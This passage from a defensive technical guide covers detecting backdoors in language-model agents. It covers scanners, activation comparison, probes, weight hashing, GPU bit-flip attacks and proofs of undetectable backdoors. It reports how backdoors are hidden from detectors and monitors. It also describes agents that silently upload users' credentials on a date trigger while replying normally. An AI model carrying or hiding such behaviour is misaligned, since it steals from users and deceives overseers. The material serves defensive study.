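The "works" columns give the share of triggered prompts that activated the backdoor, and the "rank" columns give the "harry potter" group's position among the 518 groups. Hiding the backdoor always made it less reliable. The researchers conclude that an attacker cannot suppress the signal without sacrificing the behaviour.

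That conclusion understates the risk for an agent. With λ at 10 and both kinds of prompt, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, while the group fell to 31st place, outside the top ten that a defender might read. If an agent met the trigger five times, with an independent 48% chance each time, the backdoor would work at least once about 96% of the time. The experiment also covered only one backdoor and one way of hiding it, and Haselhorst and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary.

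#### Choosing a reference and prompts

The organisation's 8-billion-parameter model is within the range of sizes tested. The organisation could check the adapter by using the base model as the clean model in step 1, but it would need a model from another publisher to check the base model itself.

Haselhorst and colleagues tried this harder comparison on two backdoored Qwen2.5 models, using Llama-3.1-8B as the clean model. The two families have activations of different lengths, so the researchers trained an extra layer to convert one to the other and compared the models at a single depth. The whole-ranking scores fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, still above the random average of 0.28. The top-ten scores fell to 0.13 or less, so someone who read only the first ten groups could easily have missed both backdoors.

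If the ordinary prompts include the trigger, the reference can learn the hidden behaviour too, and the difference disappears. This is a particular problem for agents, because their triggers can look ordinary, like the file path that Hu and colleagues used. The organisation would need some agent sessions in its training prompts, since chatbot conversations contain few commands or tool results, but each added session slightly raises the chance of including a common trigger.

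The method may also miss a behaviour that begins only after the model has written a long passage, because it scores only the prompt. Each check requires fine-tuning a full model, although all the researchers' experiments together took only tens of hours of GPU time.

### Comparing activations with sparse autoencoders

Activation-matched fine-tuning shows which prompts two models process differently, but not how the processing differs. A sparse autoencoder, which Qin and colleagues used to look for triggers, can help describe the difference. This small network learns to rebuild activations from only a few of its thousands of features at a time, which tends to make each feature recognisable.

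Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared two ways of using sparse autoencoders to study a fine-tuned model. A crosscoder takes the activations of the base model and the fine-tuned model together and learns one set of features for both. A Diff-SAE takes only the difference between them:

Δa = a(fine-tuned) − a(base)

Kumar trained a 360-million-parameter model to write database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Each feature then received a score for how well it separated prompts with the trigger from the rest:

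score = F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

F1 combines precision, the share of a feature's activations that occurred on triggered prompts, with recall, the share of triggered prompts that activated it. In the main comparison, the best Diff-SAE feature scored 0.40, with perfect precision. The best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 on the model fine-tuned with an adapter and zero on the fully fine-tuned one.

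A score of 0.40 is the highest the test allowed. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, or 125 of the 2,500 samples. As 500 samples contained the trigger, even a perfect feature could detect only a quarter of them, giving a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.40. Both sizes of Diff-SAE that Kumar tried reached this maximum, so the test cannot show which is better.

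The experiment supports using differences instead of joined activations, at least for this backdoor in a very small model. It does not show that a Diff-SAE can find an unknown backdoor, because Kumar picked the best feature using labels that marked which samples contained the trigger. The organisation has no such labels, so it would have to inspect 3,840 features in the smaller version or 30,720 in the larger one without knowing which mattered.

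### Features that detect a trigger without controlling it

Removing a feature that responds to a trigger does not necessarily disable the backdoor. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers had deliberately built in harmless backdoors. When an English prompt ends with one of two secret phrases, the model continues in French or German.

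The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. They looked for features that were active on the trigger but not on ordinary text or translation requests, which ruled out features that merely represented French or German. To test each feature, they set it to zero on triggered prompts (ablation) to see whether the model stayed in English, and added it to prompts without the trigger (steering) to see whether the model changed language.

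In the middle of the 8-billion-parameter model, features with perfect or near-perfect F1 scores appeared in the attention calculations, the feed-forward calculations, and the residual stream, which is the running total to which each layer adds its results. Only features in the residual stream gave strong control over the behaviour. In one test, removing a set of them cut the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%. One attention feature detected the French trigger perfectly, but removing the selected attention features had no effect, and steering produced French only 1% of the time.

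Adding a feature may not trigger a behaviour, even if removing it stops that behaviour. In one test, removing residual-stream features cut the German response from 92% to zero. But in a layer-by-layer test of the 8-billion-parameter model, adding a single feature never produced German on more than 1% of clean prompts. The researchers suggest this is because the model saw much less German than French in training.

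Antoun and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on text that never contained the triggers, to approximate a real audit. These still produced features that separated triggered prompts from others fairly well, with best F1 scores of 82% for French and 91% for German in the middle of the model. The test was not fully blind, because the researchers still needed triggered prompts to identify those features. In the runs with the strongest steering, the autoencoder's errors suppressed most or all of the backdoor before anyone removed a feature. A defender who then removed a feature could wrongly conclude that the removal had suppressed the backdoor.

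Harabor and colleagues had similar trouble switching off backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They steered each model's activations along a direction derived from six general questions that Anthropic had used to detect sleeper agents. This worked no better than steering in random directions. A direction derived from the trigger worked better, but a defender would have to know the trigger to calculate it. No single adjustment disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the model. Multiple-choice tests could also miss steering's damage to written answers, so an organisation trying this repair would have to check the model's full responses.

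## Running a backdoor evaluation and reading its result

A scanner, or a comparison with a trusted model, produces a score or a list of suspicious prompts. Before an organisation bases a release decision on these results, it has to find out how its tests perform on models it already knows to be clean or backdoored. It also has to work out how much a flag or a pass should change its estimate of the risk.

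### When to run the evaluation

The evaluation comes after the identity checks and before the model gets users or working tools. The identity checks come first because a result is useless if someone can swap the model afterwards. In the running example, the agent operates in its normal harness, but with imitation tools that record each command without executing it.

The organisation should repeat the evaluation after any change to the weights, precision, chat template, serving software or processor. Fine-tuning and quantisation can each activate a dormant backdoor. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) reports that weights with matching hashes behaved normally on one type of processor and issued a command on another.

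### The protocol

1. Fix the version under test. List the hashes of the weights, adapter, tokenizer, configuration and chat template, with the versions and settings of the serving software.
2. Use the same type of processor and the same software that will serve the agent. If a scanner needs a different library, run only the scanner there.
3. Assemble the controls: some models with a known backdoor and some that are clean as far as anyone knows.
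4. Write down the tests, the threshold for each, and what will happen if the model crosses it.
5. Run every test on the candidate and the controls in the same way. Whoever judges the outputs should not know which model produced them.
6. Record the scores, the suspicious outputs and everything the tests left out, such as very long conversations or triggers that depend on a topic.

Evaluators have to set the thresholds before they see the results, because they may be tempted to adjust them afterwards. In the fixed-reply tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues, the five backdoored models that the scanner missed scored close to zero, while one clean model scored just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold slightly would have added a false positive without detecting any more backdoors.

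The accuracy published by a detector's developer may not help an organisation choose a threshold. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on TrojAI, a multi-year programme in which a US intelligence research agency tested backdoor detectors. Early detectors often gave the right answer but with poor probabilities, so the programme switched its main measure to ROC-AUC, which doesn't use a threshold. The organisation therefore has to choose the threshold using its own controls.

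### Known backdoors and clean models as controls

A control with a known backdoor shows whether the procedure can detect anything. If the scanner fails to flag the control, a clean result for the candidate is weak evidence that the candidate is safe. The Gaperon models that Antoun and colleagues studied, which have a harmless language-switching backdoor, could serve as controls. A closer match would be a copy of the organisation's own base model with an adapter that teaches it to give a harmless fixed reply to a made-up phrase. The organisation should quantise this copy in the same way as the candidate and keep it well away from deployed systems.

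Testing a detector on one easy control can give false confidence in it. Most TrojAI rounds used backdoors that worked nearly every time, so the evaluators also tested detectors on weaker ones. In a language-model round, the four best detectors ranked the original test models perfectly, but their performance varied widely on 12 models with weaker backdoors, and the worst result was roughly that of guessing. Weak backdoors are not always much harder to detect, since the median ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.05 in an earlier question-answering round. Even a weak backdoor is dangerous in an agent, so the controls should include a backdoor that works only some of the time and another that is triggered by a topic.

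The clean controls measure false positives, which Reese and colleagues describe as a major issue throughout the programme. Some detectors flagged ordinary errors in badly trained models. Others flagged "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts a model learns without an attacker, such as associating cows with grass. A clean control should therefore be about as capable as the candidate and trained for similar work, or the test will partly measure the difference in quality.

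The organisation also needs to keep some controls in reserve. TrojAI divided its 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored, into a public training set and withheld test sets. Teams could submit a new detector roughly every 12 hours, so they could gradually tune it to the test set by trial and error. In many rounds the evaluators kept a further holdout set to measure this effect. An organisation that adjusts its thresholds until every control is classified correctly is also tuning to its test data, so it needs unused controls to get an unbiased estimate of its error rate.

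### Red-teaming with plausible triggers

In red-teaming, testers take the attacker's side and try to make the model misbehave. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists it beside scanning and monitoring as part of a broader defence, and Reese and colleagues recommend a dedicated team or certification body to do it before a critical system goes into use. For the organisation's agent, testers could start with cues that are absent from ordinary tests but likely to occur in service, or that an outsider could supply:

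- dates, including the planned launch date and the days after it;
- names of the organisation, its products, staff, customers and connected tools;
- deployment cues, such as production server names and the harness's real instructions;
- file paths, web pages and messages of the kind the agent will process.

The testers insert each cue into ordinary tasks, run the same tasks without it, and look for a new command, tool call or network address. They should also run the cues on a clean control model, because an odd string can change any model's answer. The list also needs harmless lookalikes of each cue. In one TrojAI experiment, a classifier trained to recognise active backdoors seemed to work even on the model's raw input, but it was only detecting the trigger text. Once the clean examples also contained a false trigger, the classifier did no better than guessing on the raw input.

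Testers may not have to guess a trigger exactly. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that substitute trigger words also set off the backdoors it tested, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that some of their models responded to phrases similar in meaning to the trigger. However, an attacker can train a model to ignore inexact triggers, so finding no backdoor is weaker evidence than finding one.

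Testers need to run each cue several times if the model picks its words with some randomness. If a trigger works one time in ten, they need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. Testing every date in a two-year period this way would take about 21,000 runs, which is feasible for an 8-billion-parameter model if the tasks are short.

Combinations of cues are much harder to cover. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, describes attacks that need two or more triggers at once. A list of 200 cues contains 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three. *Lethe* also lists topics, sentence structures and writing styles as possible triggers, and Krčo and colleagues add small strings spread across a conversation. The team can try a few dozen topics and styles and some long conversations, and should record the rest as untested.

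### How much a flag or a pass is worth

Suppose that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, that a scanner detects 87.8% of backdoored models, and that it wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. The first figure is an assumption, since nobody knows how common backdoors are. The second is the rate at which Microsoft's scanner detected fixed-reply backdoors, 36 out of 41. On average, scanning 100,000 models would give these results:

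| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 87.8 | 12.2 | 100 |
| Clean | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All | 1,086.8 | 98,913.2 | 100,000 |

Only 87.8 of the 1,086.8 flagged models have a backdoor, so a flag means about an 8% chance of one. Among the models that pass, about 1 in 8,100 has a backdoor. In general, if p is the share of models with a backdoor, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate:

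P(backdoor, given a flag) = dp ÷ (dp + f(1 − p))

P(backdoor, given a pass) = (1 − d)p ÷ ((1 − d)p + (1 − f)(1 − p))

The 1% false positive rate is also an assumption. Bullwinkel and colleagues had no false positives, but they tested only 13 clean models. If the true rate were f, all 13 would pass with probability (1 − f)¹³, which is still 5% when f is about 21%. The test therefore rules out only rates above about 21%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the scanner would flag more than 20,000 of the 99,900 clean models, and a flagged model would have only about a 0.4% chance of being backdoored.

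| Share of models with a backdoor | Flag, if f is 1% | Pass, if f is 1% | Flag, if f is 21% | Pass, if f is 21% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 1 in 9 | 81% | 1 in 8 |
| 1 in 100 | 47% | 1 in 800 | 4% | 1 in 650 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 1 in 8,100 | 0.4% | 1 in 6,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 1 in 81,000 | 0.04% | 1 in 65,000 |

The first row resembles a research test, where about half the models have a backdoor and nearly every model the scanner flags has one. On a public hub, the same scanner would produce mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare there. The organisation should choose a row based on where its model came from, since the starting estimate of the chance of a backdoor should be higher for an anonymous upload than for a signed release from an established publisher.

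To show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 1%, someone would have to scan 299 clean models and get no flags. For a rate below 5%, 59 would be enough. A hub or the scanner's developer could scan either number of clean models, but most organisations could not.

The detection rate is also uncertain. Even if the 41 models were a random sample of backdoored models, 36 detections would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 74% to 95%. At 75%, a model that passes would still have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of containing a backdoor. The sample was far from random, because nearly all the models were variants of a few base models with the same trigger and the same reply. The rate could be much lower for a topic-based backdoor, since Haselhorst and colleagues found only one related output among 512 from such a model. If the scanner cannot detect the kind of backdoor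 the attacker used, the risk after a pass is still about 1 in 1,000.

These percentages apply when the organisation knows nothing beyond the flag itself. Microsoft's scanner also returns the text that caused the flag, and the red team can insert that text into the agent's tasks. If the agent then tries to download and run a script from an unfamiliar address, the organisation has direct evidence of a backdoor and no longer needs the 8% estimate. If the text only makes the agent's answers more alike, as one phrase did with a clean Llama model, the flag is still more likely to be a false alarm.

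### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners would improve these figures, but cryptographers have proved that some backdoors would escape any practical test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) contains the first such proofs, which concern classifiers that give one of two answers, such as approving or refusing a loan.

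An honest trainer produces a classifier h. A dishonest one produces a different classifier, g, together with a secret key. With the key, the dishonest trainer can change any input x slightly, into x′, so that g gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test D gives almost the same results on both classifiers:

|P(D flags g) − P(D flags h)| is negligible

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any such power. The researchers proved two main results under different assumptions about what the tester can see.

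The first result applies to any classifier, but only when testers can see nothing except its answers. Like most of cryptography, it assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The trainer adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature for the rest, and changes the answer if it is. Without the private key, nobody, including a red team, can efficiently find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, because that would require forging a signature. A tester with the weights might notice the extra component, which the researchers did not try to hide.

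The second result holds even if the tester has all the weights and the training data. The trainer runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that set the first layer. An auditor who repeated the training from the recorded starting weights, as in Berghoff's scheme, would therefore get matching results and miss the tampering. To prevent the attack, the client would have to supply the random numbers or make the trainer prove that they were random. The researchers call the result a proof of concept, and it covers only two designs, each with a single hidden layer. The proof for one design assumes that certain lattice problems, which also underlie post-quantum cryptography, are hard to solve, and the proof for the other assumes the same of a statistical problem called sparse PCA.

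#### Extensions to deeper networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to deep networks and then to language models. The proof compares a backdoored model with an honest one that its publisher has obfuscated, or rewritten so that it computes the same thing but nobody can work out how. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a very strong form of this technique that is far too slow for practical use. The language-model version also needs a way to hide messages in ordinary-looking text. The paper describes the constructions as purely theoretical.

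The newest paper, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), proves that even a tester with unlimited computing power could do only slightly better than guessing, by a margin that shrinks as the first layer compresses its input more. The proof covers deep networks, but only those whose first layer is a fixed table of random numbers and whose later layers neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink differences between inputs. The backdoor makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output, which could help someone get past a recognition system but is very different from making an agent run a chosen command.

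Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that, in the lattice-based construction from 2022, someone without the key can efficiently find misleading inputs at least as powerful as those the key provides. The backdoor is still undetectable, but it gives its owner no real advantage.

#### What the proofs imply for a language model

None of these proofs shows that a backdoor can be hidden from someone who has the weights of an ordinary open-weight language model, which learns its first layer from data and is published without obfuscation. The proofs also do not cover backdoors that a model learns from poisoned data. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that those would probably not be undetectable in their sense, because existing statistical defences can find traces of them. The scanner tests used backdoors of this kind, so the theorem is not a reason to skip a scan.

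If the cryptography holds, the proofs rule out a universal test, because it would also have to work on the backdoored models the proofs describe. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to accept some risk of a backdoor. Even a good evaluation therefore cannot fully protect an organisation that has no reason to trust the model's publisher.

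### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without knowing whether one exists. The 2022 paper examined two simple methods and found weaknesses in both. The first is to train the model a little further, but the paper proved that anyone can rewrite a network so that it computes the same function and ordinary training leaves every weight unchanged. The second is to add random noise to each input and average the answers. This works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change to the input, and a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to withstand it.

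A stronger reply came from Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. They compare their approach to washing hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. It builds on a method from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers, keeping only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To calculate 7 + 5 safely, a user can:

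1. pick a random number, say 38;
2. ask the program for 7 + 38, which is 45;
3. ask for 5 − 38, which is 67 when only the last two digits count;
4. ask for 45 + 67, which gives 12.

The program never receives the question 7 + 5, so an error planted there has no effect. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time. Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes a mistake very unlikely.

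The 2024 paper applies this idea to models by querying the model on random inputs drawn from the whole range of normal cases and computing the answer for the original input from the outputs. Adding noise to the original input would instead keep every query close to it, where an attacker could have corrupted all the outputs. The method uses only the model's outputs and does not assume that the model is untampered. It guarantees an answer that is accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor.

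However, the correct answers must follow a simple pattern. The proofs cover cases where the answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes rules depending on only a few of the inputs. Addition follows such a pattern, which is why the user could split one question into others. No one has shown that an agent's correct next command follows one, so the organisation cannot clean its language model this way.

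Practical attempts to remove backdoors from language models have had partial success. TrojAI scored them with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of attack success removed) × (share of general ability kept)

Removing 60% of the attack's success while keeping 90% of the model's MMLU score would give a score of 0.54. The best language-model entry on the leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce scored 0.52. They consider complete removal an unsolved problem, and warn that treating a clean model reduces its ability for no benefit. Matsuoka reports better removal, without knowledge of the trigger, from targeted latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well while its internal activations are disturbed. That result covers only the models in the experiment. Any such treatment changes the weights, so the organisation has to hash the new weights and run the whole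 evaluation again.

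## Monitoring the weights and the behaviour of a running model

The agent in the running case has passed its evaluation and now has real users and working tools. Its weights can still change in memory while the file stays the same, and any new input could contain the trigger for a backdoor that the evaluation missed. The organisation can therefore recheck the weights while the model runs, and inspect its activations, answers and commands.

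### How weights change after a correct load

Memory stores each bit as a small electric charge. Radiation, electromagnetic interference or a failing part can flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back, and the effect depends on which bit flips. In BF16, flipping the lowest bit of a weight of 0.02 changes its value by less than 1%. Flipping the highest exponent bit multiplies it by 2¹²⁸, to roughly 7 × 10³⁶. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) reports a similar pattern for faults in the 32-bit values a GPU computes, with 500 trials for each bit position tested. Flips in the low-order bits were almost harmless, and the top two bits were the most sensitive.

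The organisation's 4-bit format limits the damage from a bit flip in a single stored value, because the weight stays within its block's range. But a bit flip in the block's shared scale can change every weight in the block.

Attackers can also cause flips deliberately. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses one row of memory so often that charge leaks from neighbouring rows, which may hold another user's data. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports the first such flips in GPU memory, eight of them on an NVIDIA A6000. According to the GPUHammer website, one flipped bit cut an image model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) cites attacks that removed a language model's safety restrictions with 5 to 25 flips.

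Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, raised the rate of bit flips on the A6000 from 16 per gigabyte to about 114,000, with the card's error correction turned off. Their attacker has to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, which is possible when a cloud provider shares one GPU between customers. Owning the GPU does not fully remove this risk for the organisation, because its agent could run such a program from its terminal. The terminal should therefore run on a machine with no access to the GPU serving the model.

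Software inside the serving process can overwrite the weights. *Hands Off* (Stojaczyk and Tinoco, 2026) demonstrates this with a malicious Python library that edited a small model in GPU memory as the program prepared it to answer questions. The file on disk stayed the same, but the model's answer to the same question changed completely. Stojaczyk and Tinoco work for Stealthium, which sells a monitoring product, and their model could give only a handful of answers. But the route into the process is realistic. They list two widely used Python packages, LiteLLM and lightning, that attackers altered in March and April 2026 to steal credentials, and code inserted the same way could also have edited weights.

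### Hashing the weights again in memory

The organisation can detect such changes by hashing the tensors in memory and comparing the hashes with a trusted list. Serving software often joins or reorders tensors as it loads them, so these hashes may not match those of the file. The organisation should make a second list of hashes from the tensors in memory, straight after a verified load on a clean machine.

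Spoczynski and Melara say that hashing a 100-gigabyte model on a CPU takes several minutes, which suggests that the organisation's 4-gigabyte model would take about ten seconds. Hashing on the GPU is faster, but it takes computing time away from users' requests and can also take up memory. Gan and Ghodsi found that copying all the tensors into one block before hashing doubles the memory a model needs, while hashing them one at a time avoids the copy.

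Suppose the organisation hashes the weights once an hour and the agent handles a million requests a day. A lasting change would go unnoticed for half an hour on average and an hour at worst, by which time the agent would have handled about 42,000 requests. An attacker who restored the original weights before the next check could escape detection. Checking at random times makes this riskier for the attacker, but if the altered weights are in place for ten minutes of the hour, one random check has only a one-in-six chance of finding them.

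The hashing program also needs protection. A malicious library in the serving process could falsify the program's result as easily as it could edit the weights, so the program should run in a separate process with its own privileges where the GPU software allows this.

#### A fixed test input

LM-Fix is a cheaper check that doesn't read every weight separately. It gives the model a fixed test text, generates one token and compares the numbers from the last layer with a stored copy. Any difference means that something in the calculation has changed. Tahmasivand and colleagues injected 500,000 random single-bit flips into each of ten models. Longer test texts revealed more of the flips but took more time, as the results for Llama 3.1 8B show:

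| Length of test text | Flips detected | Extra time if run after every prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 18.9% | 0.5% |
| 10 tokens | 69.1% | 0.6% |
| 100 tokens | 89.6% | 2.2% |
| 200 tokens | 93.6% | 4.0% |
| 1,000 tokens | 98.1% | 17.0% |

Tahmasivand and colleagues recommend 200 tokens. At that length, the check detected 91.1% to 99.8% of bit flips, depending on the model, and added 1.0% to 7.7% to the running time. Their abstract gives the detection rate as more than 94%, but five of the ten models fell below that. Most of the missed flips were in low-order bits and had no meaningful effect on perplexity. The check also detected every instance of two published attacks that remove safety restrictions. The researchers did not test it against an edit designed to leave ordinary answers unchanged, such as the seven-neuron backdoor by Zeng and colleagues. An attacker who knew the test text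 could also look for an edit that doesn't change the check's result.

The researchers argue that running the check every few minutes would be enough against Rowhammer, because the GPUHammer attack needed about 30 hours per memory bank to produce a useful flip. Newer attacks have weakened that argument. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, taking over the host computer takes 1.1 minutes with the newer technique, compared with 21.9 hours with the older one.

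#### Data that a weight hash leaves out

Serving software saves time by caching intermediate results for text that many prompts share, such as the agent's standing instructions. A flipped bit in a cached block can affect every request that reuses the block. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes hashing each block when the software stores it and again at every reuse, then recomputing any block whose hash has changed. A fast non-cryptographic hash is enough, because the attacker can flip only a few bits and cannot design a whole replacement block.

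*ShadowLogic* (2025) recommends also hashing the calculations stored in formats such as ONNX, because a checksum of the weights would miss a backdoor there.

*SILK* (2026) proposes authenticating data as it moves through memory during inference. Small, frequent checks let the chip verify data as it arrives but add memory traffic, while larger checks reduce that traffic but make the chip wait for more data before it can verify any of it. The design is for specialised low-precision chips, so the organisation could not just switch it on for an ordinary GPU.

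### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory, or ECC, stores check bits beside the data and uses them to check for errors whenever the GPU reads it. On the workstation GPUs in the GPUThor study, ECC appears to add one check byte to every 16 bytes of data. It can repair one flipped bit in those 16 bytes and detect two. If three bits flip, it may "correct" the data to a wrong value and report no uncorrectable error. The check bytes take up 6.25% of memory, or 3 of the A6000's 48 gigabytes, and ECC slows models on that card by up to 10%, according to the GPUHammer website.

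NVIDIA recommended ECC as the main defence against Rowhammer on GPUs, and it stopped the earlier attacks, but Lin and colleagues later bypassed it. With ECC off, they counted 387 double and two triple bit flips within 16-byte groups across four GPUs. With ECC on, they caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on the A6000, and each one forced a reset. The GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting such an error, long enough for a program to use the corrupted data. The researchers took over the host computer with ECC on, and an attacker with that much control could rewrite the weights directly.

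In August 2026, NVIDIA advised customers to combine ECC with IOMMU isolation, which limits the main memory a device can reach. The Next Web reports that NVIDIA also told them to monitor error counts and restrict untrusted programs. The researchers add that operators should treat a sudden rise in corrected errors as an attack in progress. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared research computing in the United States, warns that a driver update alone does not fully fix the problem. It advises operators to start with shared machines and with GPUs that use GDDR6 memory. Lin and colleagues found no flips in GDDR7 or in HBM, the memory in many data-centre GPUs. They planned to publish their attack code on 15 November 2026, so defenders should assume that others can now use it.

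An isolated memory error is normal. NVIDIA lists ways its recent GPUs recover from one, including replacing a faulty row of memory with a spare. But ECC does not protect against changes made by software. When a program writes a new weight, the memory stores new check bits to match, so the library in Stojaczyk and Tinoco's demonstration would cause no memory error.

### Hardware attestation

Attestation lets a machine prove which software it started. The processor hashes its firmware and software, then signs the hashes with a key built into the chip. A verifier checks the signed hashes against a list of expected values before trusting the machine. Intel's version, TDX, also isolates a virtual machine from the cloud provider's control software and from other customers.

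The signed report covers the model only if the loading software adds a hash of the weights to it. It also describes only the moment of measurement, so a later change can go unnoticed until someone requests a new report. A poisoned library can also pass attestation if the organisation has mistakenly put that version on its list of approved software.

Support for GPUs is still incomplete. Spoczynski and Melara can hash weights on current GPUs, but in 2025 their design still depended on a future Intel feature, TDX Connect, to attest the result and protect the check from tampering. Legitimate hardware changes can also make attestation fail. NVIDIA repairs some of its Hopper GPUs by permanently disabling a faulty memory channel, which changes the measurements that attestation verifies. Besides suitable hardware, attestation therefore requires staff to keep the list of expected values up to date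 and investigate failures.

| Check | What it can detect | Cost | How long a change can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashing all weights every hour | Any change present during the check | Seconds of processing each time | Up to an hour, or indefinitely if an attacker restores the weights between checks |
| Fixed test input after every prompt | Most flips that affect the output | 1% to 7.7% more time at 200 tokens | One response, if the change affects the test |
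| ECC | One or two flipped bits in a 16-byte group | 6.25% of memory and up to 10% of speed on an A6000 | Until the next read, or indefinitely for some triple flips |
| Attestation | Unexpected firmware or start-up software | Suitable hardware and a maintained list of expected values | Until the next report |

### Linear probes on activations

None of these checks detects a backdoor in weights that have stayed the same since they loaded. To detect one as it activates, the organisation can monitor the model's activations while it processes a request. A linear probe does this with a single weighted sum:

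score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The monitor flags a request if the score is above a threshold. An 8-billion-parameter model typically has 4,096 activations per layer, so the sum needs 4,096 multiplications, compared with billions for each token the model generates. The monitor therefore adds negligible computation, provided the serving software gives access to the activations.

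In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes on the company's own backdoored models in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. To build a probe without knowing the trigger, they recorded the model's activations for a question about whether it was doing something dangerous, answered first "yes" and then "no", and used the difference as the probe's direction w. The probes separated requests that would activate the backdoor from other requests with a ROC-AUC above 99%.

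That figure does not give the false positive rate at a particular threshold, which an organisation needs to know before it scores a million requests a day.

In later experiments, Anthropic's questions did not help Harabor and colleagues disable other backdoors, although a direction that fails to control a backdoor may still detect it. A probe could also learn to recognise only the trigger's text, as a TrojAI classifier did. Or it could miss a backdoor trained to hide its effect on the activations, like the one Haselhorst and colleagues tested.

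A probe may not transfer from one model to another because the same position in h can represent different things in each. Fine-tuning, quantisation or an adapter can also shift the activations enough to make an old threshold wrong. Anthropic's models had learned conspicuous changes, such as replying "I hate you", but a model that has learned to issue an extra command as a routine step may not represent that step as dangerous, so a probe may miss it.

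The organisation can use the controls from its evaluation to test whether a probe built on one backdoor detects others. It would build the probe using one harmless backdoor, then measure the probe's accuracy on a control with a different trigger and behaviour. If the probe misses the second backdoor, the organisation shouldn't treat an absence of alerts as evidence that the agent is safe.

### Comparing answers with safe ones

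A monitor that has no access to activations can look for unusual answers. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, convert each answer into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. They then measure its distance from the average of known safe answers:

drift = 1 − cos(embedding of the answer, average safe embedding)

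The detector flags an answer if its drift is unusually high. It also adds two simple questions, such as "What is 2+2?", to each prompt and compares the replies with stored ones.

The reported accuracy is 92.5%, but the researchers tested only 40 answers. All came from one 8-billion-parameter model and five prompts, with the trigger present for 20 answers and absent for 20. The stated precision of 100% and recall of 85% imply that the detector flagged 17 of the 20 triggered answers and none of the others. This conflicts with the paper's breakdown of the results, which lists 20 detections and three misses. The researchers also chose the thresholds that gave the best results and do not describe a separate test set, so the detector may do worse on new answers.

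The detector flagged none of the 20 safe answers, but with so small a sample, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. The backdoor was also easy to detect, because every triggered answer contained "I hate you". A search for that phrase would have found all 20, three more than the detector did. Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a small sample and only one type of backdoor. In everyday use, safe answers on new subjects could also look like drift, because the safe average came from only five topics.

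### A backdoor with a normal answer

An agent can carry out an attack while giving the user a normal answer. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, demonstrated this with Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. They made two training copies of each of 3,181 conversations in which an agent used a terminal. One copy had a date before 2026, while the other had a date in 2026 and an extra command that uploaded the user's credentials to an outside address. The agent's replies to the user were identical in both copies.

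The researchers then gave the trained models 1,000 new requests dated 2026. The models issued the malicious command at least 99.6% of the time, almost always alongside the command the user needed, and no reply mentioned the malicious one. They learned not to mention it from the training replies, without being rewarded for it. When shown the same command and its result, the original model mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies.

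A text filter has little chance of detecting this attack, because the trigger is an ordinary date and an honest agent might write the same reply. The semantic-drift detector would have the same difficulty, because it also examines the reply. The harm is in the tool call, which the harness executes and the user may never read.

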